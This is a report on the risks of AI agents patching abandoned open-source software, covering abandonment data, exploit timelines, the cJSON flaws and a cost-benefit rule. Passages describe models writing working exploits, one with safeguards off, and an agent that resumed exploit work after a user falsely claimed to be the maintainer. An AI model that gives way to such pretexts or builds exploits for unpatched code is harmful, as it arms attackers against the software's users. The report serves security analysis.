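# Letting AI agents patch and upgrade abandoned software: the risks and how to manage them

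## Abandoned software and the agents that could repair it

Abandoned software is code that is still in use but has no one who reliably answers reports, reviews changes and publishes releases. Much of it is open source code that volunteers, students or companies wrote, put online for anyone to use, and later stopped maintaining. Other programs still depend on it, and a security flaw in it remains until someone outside the project fixes it.

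AI agents can now do a good part of that repair work. An agent here is an AI model that reads code, edits it, runs tools and tests, and repeats this towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. The question is therefore whether an agent should be allowed to change a program that no human maintains. Known flaws stay open to attackers if agents are refused permission, but an agent's changes put new code into other people's programs when the person best placed to spot a mistake has gone.

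### How code reaches its users

A package is a bundle of code that does a particular job, such as comparing two pieces of data. Its author usually keeps the source code in a public repository on a site such as GitHub and uploads each release to a registry, such as PyPI or npm, where developers can download packages by name. A program that needs the package to work lists it as a dependency, and a tool called a package manager downloads it. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a developer who adds one may bring in dozens more without looking at them. According to *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), a yearly report from Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools, 64% of the open-source components in a typical codebase are indirect dependencies of this kind. Developers call the original project upstream, and everyone who builds on or ships its code downstream.

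Some code reaches users by other routes, and a patch in the original repository may have to pass through several other parties before it protects anyone. Linux distributions such as Debian repackage upstream code and can add their own patches. Some developers copy a dependency's source code into their project, as many do with cJSON, a small C library for reading JSON data. Normal updates do not reach these vendored copies, and inventories often miss them. Black Duck's auditors found 16% of components only by matching code fragments, examining compiled files or searching by hand. Manufacturers also build packages into routers and cameras, whose owners get a fix only when the manufacturer issues new software for the device.

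### What a maintainer does

A maintainer has to know what a program is meant to do as well as write its code. Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes projects where the code works and the tests pass, but the one person who understood why has left. This is common in numerical and parsing code, where that person may have implemented an algorithm from a paper ten years ago and never documented it. The people who remain make small changes at the edges and are afraid to touch the core.

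Maintainers also review changes that others propose. Scorecard, an automated tool that grades the security practices of open-source projects, does not count reviews by bots or AI as code review because, according to its documentation, they provide no confidence that a second person understands the change. Better models do not remove this objection, since it has little to do with how good the AI is at finding mistakes.

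A fix must also be released, and a registry accepts new versions of a package only from accounts with publishing rights. *weekend at bernies* (Nesbitt, 2026) identifies 1,414 little-maintained or unmaintained packages with only one such account. If the account's owner has lost the login, a finished fix can be public in the repository, but package managers won't install it.

The last duty is answering reports. *What About Our Bug?* studied 30,340 bug reports across 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages and found that the median project's responsiveness was 70%. Healthy projects therefore leave many reports unresolved, so one unanswered message is weak evidence that a project is abandoned.

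An unanswered report matters most when it concerns security. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainer in private and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public. The flaw may then receive a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. If the software has no maintainer, the period ends and the record appears with no fixed version to install. Nesbitt counted 110 published advisories like this among heavily used packages. Once the details are public, the time to exploit has begun. This is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first observed attack, though sources measure it differently.

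An abandoned package can also block security fixes in its dependencies, even if it has no flaw itself. Some packages accept only a narrow range of versions of a dependency. If the dependency's maintainers release a security fix in a version outside that range, everyone downstream of the abandoned package stays on a vulnerable version, because nobody is there to edit the one line that sets the range.

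### Why "no commits in two years" misleads

The usual test for abandonment is the date of the last commit (the last recorded change to the code), but this test groups together packages in very different conditions.

Some inactive projects are finished. Scorecard's documentation gives the example of a library that determines whether a number is even, which would need a change only if the programming language changed. Other projects go a year or more without activity, but somebody still merges a fix when one arrives. Others have nobody left to maintain them. All three kinds can look the same from the outside until someone reports a serious problem.

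The test can also miss abandoned code in a busy repository. A project's developers may be working on version 4 while most users remain on version 1, which nobody has maintained in years. The project's daily commits don't help those users, who need a backport, an existing fix adapted to an older version of the same code. Nesbitt also describes repositories in which every recent commit comes from a bot that updates dependencies or from a scheduled coding agent, and no human reads any of them. Agents could make this problem worse, because a package they keep updated will pass every activity check even if nobody is responsible for it.

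The broadest figure for commercial software comes from Black Duck, which audited 947 codebases in 17 industries between November 2024 and October 2025 and found that 93% contained components with no development activity in two years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the codebases held 1,180 open-source components on average and a single inactive one is enough to count a codebase in the 93%. If inactive components were spread randomly, a rate of about one in 440 would produce that result in codebases of average size. The sample is also limited to companies that commissioned audits for mergers and acquisitions, regulatory compliance or internal risk assessment. Black Duck sells tools for finding such components and treats them as abandoned based on inactivity alone. Its figure supports the claim that nearly every company in the sample ships some code that hasn't been developed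 for years, but it doesn't show how much of that code is abandoned.

Nesbitt asked a better question, which was whether anyone would respond to a report or proposed change. He examined 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen package managers. He counted a repository as dead only if its owner had archived it (marked it read-only), or if people had filed issues or proposed changes in the past year and nobody with write access had responded. He found that 12.1% were dead, 48.8% were active, and 20.2% were dormant but still had someone who responded. The remaining 18.9% had received no reports or proposals, so it is unknown whether anyone would respond. The share with nobody left is therefore between 12% and 31%. Many of the most depended-on dead packages are tiny JavaScript utilities, with three to five million repositories relying on each. They contain little that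 could go wrong, and people have little reason to check them.

An earlier study by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, found a similar order of magnitude using a different method. It counted a package with two years of inactivity as abandoned only if it had previously had at least two years of regular maintenance or its maintainers had announced the end of the project. By that rule, 15% of 28,100 widely used npm packages became abandoned between 2015 and 2020. The study excluded a further 7,124 packages whose activity had always been too low to distinguish abandonment from normal maintenance. A looser rule that allowed three commits a year included too many finished packages.

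*MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It scored 11,047 Debian packages on commits, handling of proposed changes, and popularity, and rated 62.2% of those that looked up to date by version number as high risk. The paper rightly points out that a package whose upstream has stopped will always look up to date, because no newer version exists. But 62.2% is probably too high as an estimate of abandonment. For the 44% of packages that had received no proposed changes, the formula uses only commits and popularity. A finished library in that group with no commits in the 18-month window can score at most 15 out of 100, which the paper labels "effective abandonment".

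The practical argument for repairing abandoned software in place is that most projects that depend on it keep using it. Miller and colleagues found that only 18% of active projects that depended directly on an abandoned package removed it, and those took 13.5 months on average. Some projects may have had no reason to hurry. In interviews with 22 maintainers for *Designing Abandabot*, the importance of an abandoned dependency varied with how deeply a project relied on it, whether alternatives existed, how much its function mattered and what outside pressures applied.

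### How an agent repairs a flaw

A patching agent reads a report of a flaw, reproduces the flaw, finds the cause, edits the code, builds the program, tests it and submits the patch. It usually repeats the middle steps several times. Abandonment affects some of these steps far more than others.

The agent starts with the report, which describes the flaw and may include a proof of concept (PoC), an input or procedure that triggers the flaw to show it is real. Many reports are wrong, and an active maintainer can say so or explain that the odd behaviour is deliberate, but in an abandoned project the agent has nobody to ask.

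To reproduce the flaw, the agent must build the vulnerable version and run the PoC against it. Benchmarks make this easy. SEC-bench, a test set that *PatchBench* (2026) examines, supplies each task with code that compiles, a crash report, a working PoC and the commands for checking the patch. Abandoned code may come with none of these. The original build may have depended on a service that has closed or a tool that existed only on the maintainer's laptop. Sometimes the source is missing too. Nesbitt reports that about 1.7% of npm packages and 4% of those on Packagist, the registry for PHP, point to a repository that no longer exists. An agent can reconstruct an environment but may be unable to confirm that its build matches the program people run.

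Finding the cause of a bug is the part of a repair that abandonment affects least, because the evidence is mostly in the code. For example, if a program crashes while copying a long name into memory, an agent can trace the crash back to an earlier line that calculated the wrong length.

Correcting the calculation would be a root-cause fix, which removes the defect for every input. Refusing names as long as the one in the PoC would be a symptom fix, which blocks the known trigger but leaves the defect in place. Even for a root-cause fix, the agent has to decide whether the program should accept very long names, shorten them or reject them. Documentation or a maintainer would settle this. Without either, the agent has to infer the intended behavior from the faulty code.

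Building the edited program raises the problem of old environments again, and can require further changes to the code. If the code needs a version of Python that nobody supports any more, the agent may have to modernise other parts just to get it running.

The agent then runs the PoC again, followed by whatever tests the project has. Lbath and colleagues define a correct patch as one that removes the cause without breaking the software, and they treat passing the PoC and the tests as necessary but insufficient. Passing a thin test suite is very weak evidence that a patch is correct. The patch may still cause a silent behaviour change, a difference in what the program does for legitimate users that no test or error message reveals. To look for such changes, the agent can use differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. This works as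 well on abandoned code as on any other, but somebody still has to decide which differences are acceptable.

The process can stop altogether when the agent submits its patch. An agent would normally open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and merges. Nesbitt found 243 dead repositories that had received at least one pull request in the past year and merged none. Someone can instead start a fork, a copy of the project that is developed separately, often under a new name, but then every user has to switch to it. Alternatively, a body acting as a maintainer of last resort could publish fixes for packages that have no active maintainer. Most registries' abandonment rules let a new owner take over a package's name but include no procedure for publishing a single fix.

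### Degrees of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues grade agents by what remains for a person to do, on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation.

| Level | The agent's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specified steps | Plans the work and specifies the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task | Prepares each target and helps when the agent gets stuck |
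| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many over long periods | Nothing within the task |

Publicly available systems have reached A4 for patching, and most of their patches hold up, though each is still worth checking. Systems open only to selected partners have done better. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching pipeline for such partners, 0.53% of fixes had to be rolled back. That rate is impressive, but it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reversed, and an abandoned package may have nobody to do either. Lbath and colleagues also call remediation the least measured part of their survey, because the evidence that agents can check patches comes mostly from the systems' developers.

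The scale measures what an agent can do, so having a person check the result afterwards does not lower its level. How much the agent is allowed to do is a separate decision. The most cautious option is for the agent to draft a patch that a person reviews and submits. With more freedom, the agent opens the pull request itself and a person decides whether to merge it. The agent might also merge changes that pass automatic checks, while a person approves each release. With the most freedom, it publishes releases unattended, and package managers can install code that no human has read.

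The arrangements in between depend on someone with authority over the project to approve the merge or the release, and an abandoned package has no such person. Unless another body takes on that role, the only options are a draft that each downstream user reviews and applies to their own copy, or a release to everybody with no one in charge of it.

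## How fast disclosed flaws are attacked

Attackers sometimes exploit flaws very soon after disclosure, but public records don't show that they have sped up since AI agents became able to find and exploit them. The main argument for letting agents publish fixes unattended, that attackers no longer leave time for human review, therefore has mixed support. A patch that waits two weeks for a reviewer would come too late if criminals exploited the flaw within days. But speed matters less for abandoned software, because a flaw that nobody fixes stays open however long the first attacker takes.

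### The shrinking average

The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its estimate of the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, according to Lbath and colleagues, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. It also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

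Mandiant's mean can be negative because it counts days from the patch's release and includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. If attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 30 days after it, the mean is (7 × −20 + 3 × 30) ÷ 10, or −5 days. With five flaws in each group, it is +5 days. A change in the share of zero-days can therefore move the mean by ten days even if no attacker works faster.

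Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis were zero-days, meaning they were exploited before a patch was available. Attackers also became quicker at exploiting flaws that already had a patch (n-days), which explains part of the fall in the average time to exploitation.

Patching faster after disclosure can protect people whom attackers haven't yet reached, but it can't prevent the first attack on a zero-day, which has already happened. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patches were released and three more exploited afterwards. A quick update would have helped against the later three, but only finding the flaw earlier or limiting what an intruder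 could reach would have helped against the first two.

AI doesn't explain most of the decline either. The mean had fallen to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### What the catalogues record

If agents were helping attackers move faster, the effect should be visible in 2026, when many more flaws were disclosed. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Part of this growth comes from software owners searching their own code. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, against 1.6-fold for records issued by third parties.

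Lbath and colleagues compared these records with CISA's catalogue, which includes a flaw once the agency has reliable evidence of an attack. The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend. The median delay from the record to public exploit code rose to 5 days in 2026, from 1 or 2 days in each of the previous six years.

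VulnCheck, which keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, has mixed evidence on whether attacks are getting faster. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had exploited 23.6% of the flaws in the 2024 catalogue, and 28.96% in 2025, on or before the day the CVE record appeared. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that this share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, but the median time between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in the catalogue also fell, from 120 days to 80. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200, despite the large number of new records. The 1% in its title refers to 14 exploited flaws out of 1,061 that people had found using AI tools.

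The security company Flashpoint's figures are very different from these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports that time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. The sources differ so much largely because they measure different intervals.

| Source | Start | End | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known attack | Mean of 63 days (2018–2019) | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimate) |
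| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | CISA listing | Median of 8.5 days (2024) | Median of 5.0 days (2025) |
| Infosecurity Magazine, for Flashpoint | Disclosure | Exploitation | 745 days (2020) | 44 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | VulnCheck listing | Median of 120 days (2025) | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2–5 days (2022) | Median of 2–5 days (2026) |

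The 90-day limit in the last row makes recent records comparable with older ones, which have had more time to be listed. But it can also hide an acceleration in attacks. If attackers now take 20 days to exploit flaws that used to take them 200, those flaws enter the sample for the first time and push the median up. CISA also lists a flaw once it is confident of an attack, which may be well after the attack itself.

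The date of a CVE record is also becoming a less reliable starting point for measuring how fast flaws are attacked. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to rclone's advisories in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. An attack ten days after a public fix can therefore seem to come before disclosure if disclosure is dated by the CVE record.

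This data is thinnest for abandoned software. The time from patch to attack can't be measured for a flaw that is never patched. Mandiant's count of zero-days excludes end-of-life technologies, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* by matthewnichols (2024), a Google community manager. Flashpoint says that thousands of disclosed flaws a year never receive a CVE number, and an abandoned project has no maintainer to request one. Flaws that do have a CVE record may still wait for details such as severity scores, which the US National Vulnerability Database adds. Since April 2026 the database has given priority to flaws under known attack and flaws in federal or critical software, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, and other records have no scheduled date for these additions.

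Lbath and colleagues give two possible readings of their results. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using agents at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. It isn't possible to tell from the records which reading is right. The first offers no reassurance about abandoned software, because it has no maintainer to handle the findings. If the second is right, the calm could end whenever attackers change their habits.

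### From a public fix to a working exploit

Experiments show that attackers could already be much faster than the catalogues suggest. Comparing the code before and after a patch reveals which lines changed, and an attacker can work back from those lines to an input that triggers the flaw. If the patch corrects the calculation of a name's length, for instance, the attacker would naturally try long names. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the period when some devices still lack the patch the "patch gap".

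Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that had become public after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't recall an existing exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives the Windows results. The model produced its first proof of concept within 31 minutes and crashed the system with 18 of the 21 flaws. It built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. SecurityWeek reports that it produced 16 working exploits across both targets. Anthropic's publicly available models also produced some when the researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

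Restricting access to the strongest models doesn't keep this ability away from attackers. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

An attacker with an exploit still has to find vulnerable machines and have a reason to break into them. Help Net Security reports that in Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of flaws with a public exploit or proof of concept had no known attacks. That figure predates agents that can do much of the other work in an attack, but it helps explain how exploits can become easier to develop without an immediate rise in recorded attacks.

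These experiments support installing a published fix quickly more strongly than they support publishing one quickly. Publishing a fix for an abandoned package shows attackers where the flaw is, which makes users easier to attack until they install the fix. Many users install updates late, and those with vendored copies may never receive them.

### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not even need to see a fix to exploit a flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues that an agent can now find and exploit a flaw from a rough idea of where it is. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, received a private report in August 2026 about a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder that a server is meant to share.

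Before examining the patch, he asked an agent to investigate how the affected code processed file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed and found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit for a local server in under a minute. He later opened a public pull request with the fix. About ten minutes after that, his website began receiving attempts at the same kind of attack.

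Madhavapeddy criticizes the embargo, the practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. An embargo works if other people are unlikely to find the flaw without the details. He thinks a mailing-list question or an odd commit could now be enough of a hint for them to find it. He cites an experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't.

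The ten-minute figure is the weakest part of his case, because automated scanners routinely try path traversal on web servers and he doesn't report how many such requests his site received before the pull request. His own experiment is more persuasive, though his agent had more than a rumour to go on, since it started with the right code and the right kind of flaw. A CVE description is also more than a rumour. But GPT-4 is far behind current models, which can work with much less help.

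A serious flaw in PHP, the language behind WordPress and Drupal, better supports his conclusion. In another post, Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline from Wiz Research, which found the flaw with AI models and reported it on 24 August 2026. PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the embargo ended, as Lbath and colleagues note. Independent discovery could explain the early attempts without any rumour, but it also defeats an embargo. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of secret zero-days each year. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

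An embargo on an abandoned package is useful only if someone outside the project uses the time to prepare a fix and a way to release it. An agent that instead opens a pull request in the abandoned repository may do harm, because attackers can read the proposed patch but nobody merges it, so users have no new version to install.

### When no fix is coming

For maintained software, the time to exploit matters because users are safe if the fix reaches them before attackers do. Abandoned software has no maintainer to release a fix, so the chance that anyone ever attacks the flaw matters more than how soon the first attack comes.

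Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that someone attacks a particular flaw. A project that fixes it after one month exposes its users to a 2% risk. If nobody fixes it for five years, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Real risks rise and fall, but the comparison helps in deciding how long a repair can wait. At 2% a month, two weeks spent checking a patch add about one percentage point of risk, a small increase worth accepting if the check catches a bad patch. At 50% a month, the same two weeks add about 29 points.

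How quickly to patch depends on the particular flaw, and evidence that attackers are already using it should count for far more than an industry average. CISA's current directive similarly recommends patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation, an attack is easy to automate, the impact is high or the system is publicly exposed, according to VulnCheck.

The monthly risk used to be low for obscure programs because looking for flaws in them wasn't worth an expert's time. Alderson, a software developer, tested whether that still holds. He asked Claude to suggest abandoned programs that people still used, and chose an old PHP application. When the agent only read the code, it reported flaws that weren't directly exploitable. He then had it run the application in a container, where it could try each idea and see the result, and look only for attacks that would work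 through a simple web request.

Within two or three minutes the agent found a promising attack, but the application's input filter blocked it. Two minutes later the agent found an encoding that got past the filter, and wrote a complete exploit that let an attacker run any code on the server. At one point it stopped, saying it couldn't do this kind of work, but it continued when Alderson claimed to be the program's maintainer. He emailed the project's security address and had received no reply three weeks later. He estimates from a search of internet-facing machines that thousands of servers run the application.

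Alderson suspects that someone could automate the whole process and collect dozens or hundreds of such exploits within days. He didn't try it, and one unnamed old PHP application isn't enough to tell how many abandoned programs could be exploited this easily. But other evidence makes his concern plausible. Lbath and colleagues found that, among bugs of known age, severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. They also cite a campaign in which AI agents broke into hundreds of online retailers at a cost of $25 per target. At that price, a program with a known flaw isn't much safer for having only a few hundred users.

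## Choosing between patching, replacing, isolating and leaving alone

People who use abandoned code can deal with a flaw by patching the code, removing it, replacing it, limiting what it can reach, or deciding that the flaw doesn't matter to them. Patching is sometimes a poor option. The recent history of cJSON, the C library that many developers copy into their own projects, shows why the choice is hard.

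### The cJSON case

Programs use cJSON to read and write JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. It is part of ESP-IDF, the development kit for Espressif's microcontrollers, and of much server software. In July 2026, *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON* by the security researcher Rogers described 33 flaws he had found with a mix of AI and manual testing. The first thirteen are memory errors and a way to overload the program. Most of the other twenty are logic mistakes that lose data or change the wrong part of a document without reporting an error.

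All 33 flaws were in the latest release, 1.7.19, and in the current source code. People had reported several of them before, in some cases years earlier and with a working proof of concept, and nobody had answered. A few of the reports included a patch that nobody had merged. Rogers advised anyone who uses cJSON on data from untrusted sources to consider moving to another library. He also warned against simply merging the waiting patches, because some introduced new bugs.

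Some of the fixes that did reach users were faulty too. OSV's *openSUSE-SU-2026:20340-1* (2026) lists the changes in version 1.7.19, and Rogers found problems in three of the functions they touched:

- A new check in the function that replaces an item's text rejects some legitimate calls, such as one that assigns an item the text it already has.
- A new limit stops the copying function after 10,000 levels of nested data. In the project's own test build the program runs out of memory for nested calls at about 7,400 levels, so the test that somebody wrote for this bug crashes.
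- The function that detaches an item from a document had a check for empty containers. Its author rewrote the check two days later and left that condition out, so the function can crash again.

According to the changelog of cJSON (2025), version 1.7.11 corrected a memory error in 2019 in the function that strips spaces from a document, and version 1.7.12 corrected an infinite loop in the same function a month later. Launchpad's *infinite loop in patched cJSON_Minify function* reports that the first fix had caused the loop, and that Ubuntu had shipped the first fix without the second. The missing fix was two lines long. Anyone who takes a single patch from a project's history should therefore look for later corrections to it.

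### What has happened since

A fixed version, 1.7.20, does not appear to have been released. The changelog dates 1.7.19 to 9 September 2025, and Debian's tracking page, *cjson*, shows that its newest package still used that version on 30 November 2026. By June 2026 the project had accepted several fixes without releasing them, and Zeckma (2026) bundled these into a patch for Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system from source. A test based on the date of the last commit would therefore have rated cJSON as active. But when CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, handled a separate flaw in July 2026, attempts to contact the project's creator failed (*CVE-2026-16554*, 2026).

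On 30 July, Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle forwarded Rogers's post to oss-security, an open-source security mailing list. There, Funk (2026) criticised the post for complaining about maintainers who are presumably unpaid. Gutmann (2026) replied that people who report bugs deserve thanks, whether or not they used AI. Funk answered that maintainers owe nobody fixes and are free to become inactive. He is right about that, so cJSON's users have to arrange their own repairs.

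Just before Debian patched cJSON, its *Information on source package cjson* page listed six open CVE records affecting every release the page covered. On 26 November, 120 days after the first CVE records based on Rogers's post, Debian uploaded a patched version of 1.7.19 that fixed at least four of the six. None of the seven patches in the package is marked as sent upstream, so other users have to find them for themselves.

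Most Debian users didn't have the fix by the end of November either. Debian's *CVE-2026-87933* shows that the current stable release was waiting for a routine update. Debian had postponed the repair for the previous release with the note "Revisit when fixed upstream", but an upstream fix may never come. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-67215 cJSON* (2026), a ticket for another of the flaws, listed no fixed version when someone last edited it in August. Three CVE records cite Rogers's post, so a company that relies on CVE records alone would miss most of his list.

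Debian's automatic checks provide limited evidence that the patches are safe. cJSON's own tests passed on all seven processor types that had reported results, but rtpengine, the only dependent program Debian listed, had no meaningful tests. The patched version also spent only a few days in Debian's unstable branch before moving on, which gave users little time to notice a problem.

### Seven options

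| Option | When it makes sense | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Attackers can't reach the flaw, or would gain little from it | Whoever ships the program |
| Remove | The program doesn't need the code | The program's developers |
| Replace | Untrusted data reaches the code and a maintained alternative exists | The program's developers |
| Isolate | Nobody can change the code soon, or it probably has more flaws | Whoever runs the program |
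| Patch narrowly | A small change closes a known flaw | Anyone who builds their own copy, or a distribution for its users |
| Upgrade | A newer release contains the fix | Anyone who builds their own copy, or a distribution for its users |
| Rewrite | The code has many flaws of one kind and will stay in use for years | A team that will maintain the result |

Removing unused code deserves more attention than it gets, because a program often needs only part of a package. Attackers reach four of the six cJSON flaws through one optional file, `cJSON_Utils.c`. That file handles JSON Patch, a standard format for describing edits to a JSON document, which is unrelated to software patches. A program that only reads JSON can leave the file out. That protects it from the four flaws, and from any undiscovered ones in that file, without new code.

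Replacing cJSON protects against more, but it takes longer and can break things. Miller and colleagues found that active npm projects that removed an abandoned dependency took over a year on average to do so. A stricter library may also reject documents that cJSON accepts. When Rogers ran cJSON on 318 standard test documents, its only errors were accepting 17 invalid documents, such as one with a number written as 01. If customers send such documents, their requests will start to fail when the library is replaced.

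Isolation means running the code in a separate process with few permissions, or filtering what reaches it. It works against undiscovered flaws, which matters for a library where one researcher found 33. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found the best evidence for established secure-design practices and the least for defences built on language models. But a sandbox can't stop the program from producing wrong answers. If cJSON deletes the wrong entry from a customer's record, the incorrect record leaves the sandbox as ordinary output.

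Upgrading helps users of older copies, though the latest cJSON release still has all the flaws Rogers describes. Upgrading also brings in changes unrelated to security, including the check that now rejects legitimate calls. A narrow patch avoids most of those changes, but somebody has to adapt it whenever the surrounding code changes.

Rewriting the program in a language that prevents memory errors, such as Rust, would deal with most of the first thirteen flaws. A faithful translation would carry over most of the rest, because they are mistakes about what the program should do. If the translator corrected them, the program would behave differently for some existing users.

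### A rule for deciding whether to patch

A simple comparison can settle many cases. Patch when

**chance the patch closes the flaw × expected attack loss > chance of breakage × cost of breakage + expected loss from new flaws**

The expected attack loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The new flaws are the ones the patch introduces.

Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000, for an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The table compares a weak patch with a good one over the first year, assuming that a breakage costs $20,000. All of these figures are invented.

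| | Weak patch | Good patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing the flaw | 46% | 80% |
| Attack loss avoided | $4,600 | $8,000 |
| Chance of breakage | 20% | 3% |
| Expected cost of breakage | $4,000 | $600 |
| Left to cover new flaws | $600 | $7,400 |
| Yearly attack chance needed to cover the breakage | 1.7% | 0.15% |

The weak patch passes by only $600. If it introduces a new flaw that adds 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $500,000 attack, the company gains nothing. A day of an engineer's time could also use up that $600, because the rule leaves out the cost of preparing and checking the patch. The good patch passes by enough to cover both the added risk and the engineer's time.

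The last row matters most in practice because nobody knows the chance of an attack precisely. The weak patch is worthwhile if the chance is 2% but not if it is 1.5%, and no company can estimate it precisely enough to know which is right. The good patch is worthwhile even if the true chance is a tenth of the estimate. Improving and testing the patch is therefore usually more useful than refining the forecast. In this example, turning the weak patch into the good one is worth $6,800 in the first year.

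Public scores give a rough idea of how likely an attack is. OSV's *CVE-2026-67215* (2026) rates one cJSON flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity, but Docker's *CVE-2026-67215* gives it only 0.35% on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. For another cJSON flaw, OffSeq's *A vulnerability was found in DaveGamble cJSON up to 1.7.19* (2026) gives 0.5% and had found no attacks by 25 October. If these chances stayed constant, they would come to about 4% and 6% a year. They cover attacks on anyone, so the chance for a single user should usually be lower. A high severity score indicates how bad an attack could be, so it is a mistake to treat it as a sign that one is likely.

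The chance of closing the flaw varies widely with the agent and the kind of flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. Even the good patch in the example is less reliable than those fixes.

The one-year comparison also understates the case for patching abandoned software. A breakage usually happens once, soon after the update, but attack losses recur every year until somebody fixes the flaw. If the company expects to run the program for five more years, the weak patch avoids $23,000 of attack losses for the same $4,000. The difference is $19,000, which leaves $3,800 a year to cover new flaws. A patch that silently produces wrong results is an exception, because its cost also grows until someone notices.

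A patch that passes the rule is better than doing nothing, but another option may be better still. Suppose, again with invented figures, that isolating the program would reduce the damage from an attack to $50,000. The expected attack loss would then fall from $10,000 to $1,000 a year. With the program isolated, the weak patch would cost $4,000 and avoid only $460 of losses in the first year, and the good patch would have a net benefit of only $200. The company should therefore estimate the value of a patch after any quick protections are in place.

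### When publishing the fix helps attackers

The rule works for a company that patches its own copy in private. Someone who publishes a fix also has to consider every other user, because the fix can help attackers until those users install it. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for client software in companies can take over six months to reach 90% of machines. openSUSE shipped cJSON 1.7.19 in March 2026, six months after its release.

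Suppose 100 companies use the same package, and each has an expected attack loss of $10,000 a year, as in the example, for a total of $1 million a year. Someone publishes the good patch, but only 30 of the companies install it.

If publication doesn't change attackers' behaviour, the 70 companies that didn't update still expect to lose $700,000 between them. The other 30 expect to lose $2,600 each: $2,000 because the patch may fail to close the flaw, and $600 from breakage. The total falls to $778,000, so publication saves $222,000.

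If the published fix raises the yearly chance of attack from 2% to 3%, the companies that didn't update expect to lose $1,050,000, and those that did expect to lose $108,000. The total of $1,158,000 is more than they would expect to lose if nobody had published the fix. Publishing stops being worthwhile once the chance of attack rises above about 2.6%, or about 6.8% if 90 companies update. With the weak patch and 30 companies updating, a rise from 2% to just over 2.04% cancels the benefit.

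These totals also don't show that risk shifts from the companies that update to those that don't. The latter become less safe because of a decision they may never hear about.

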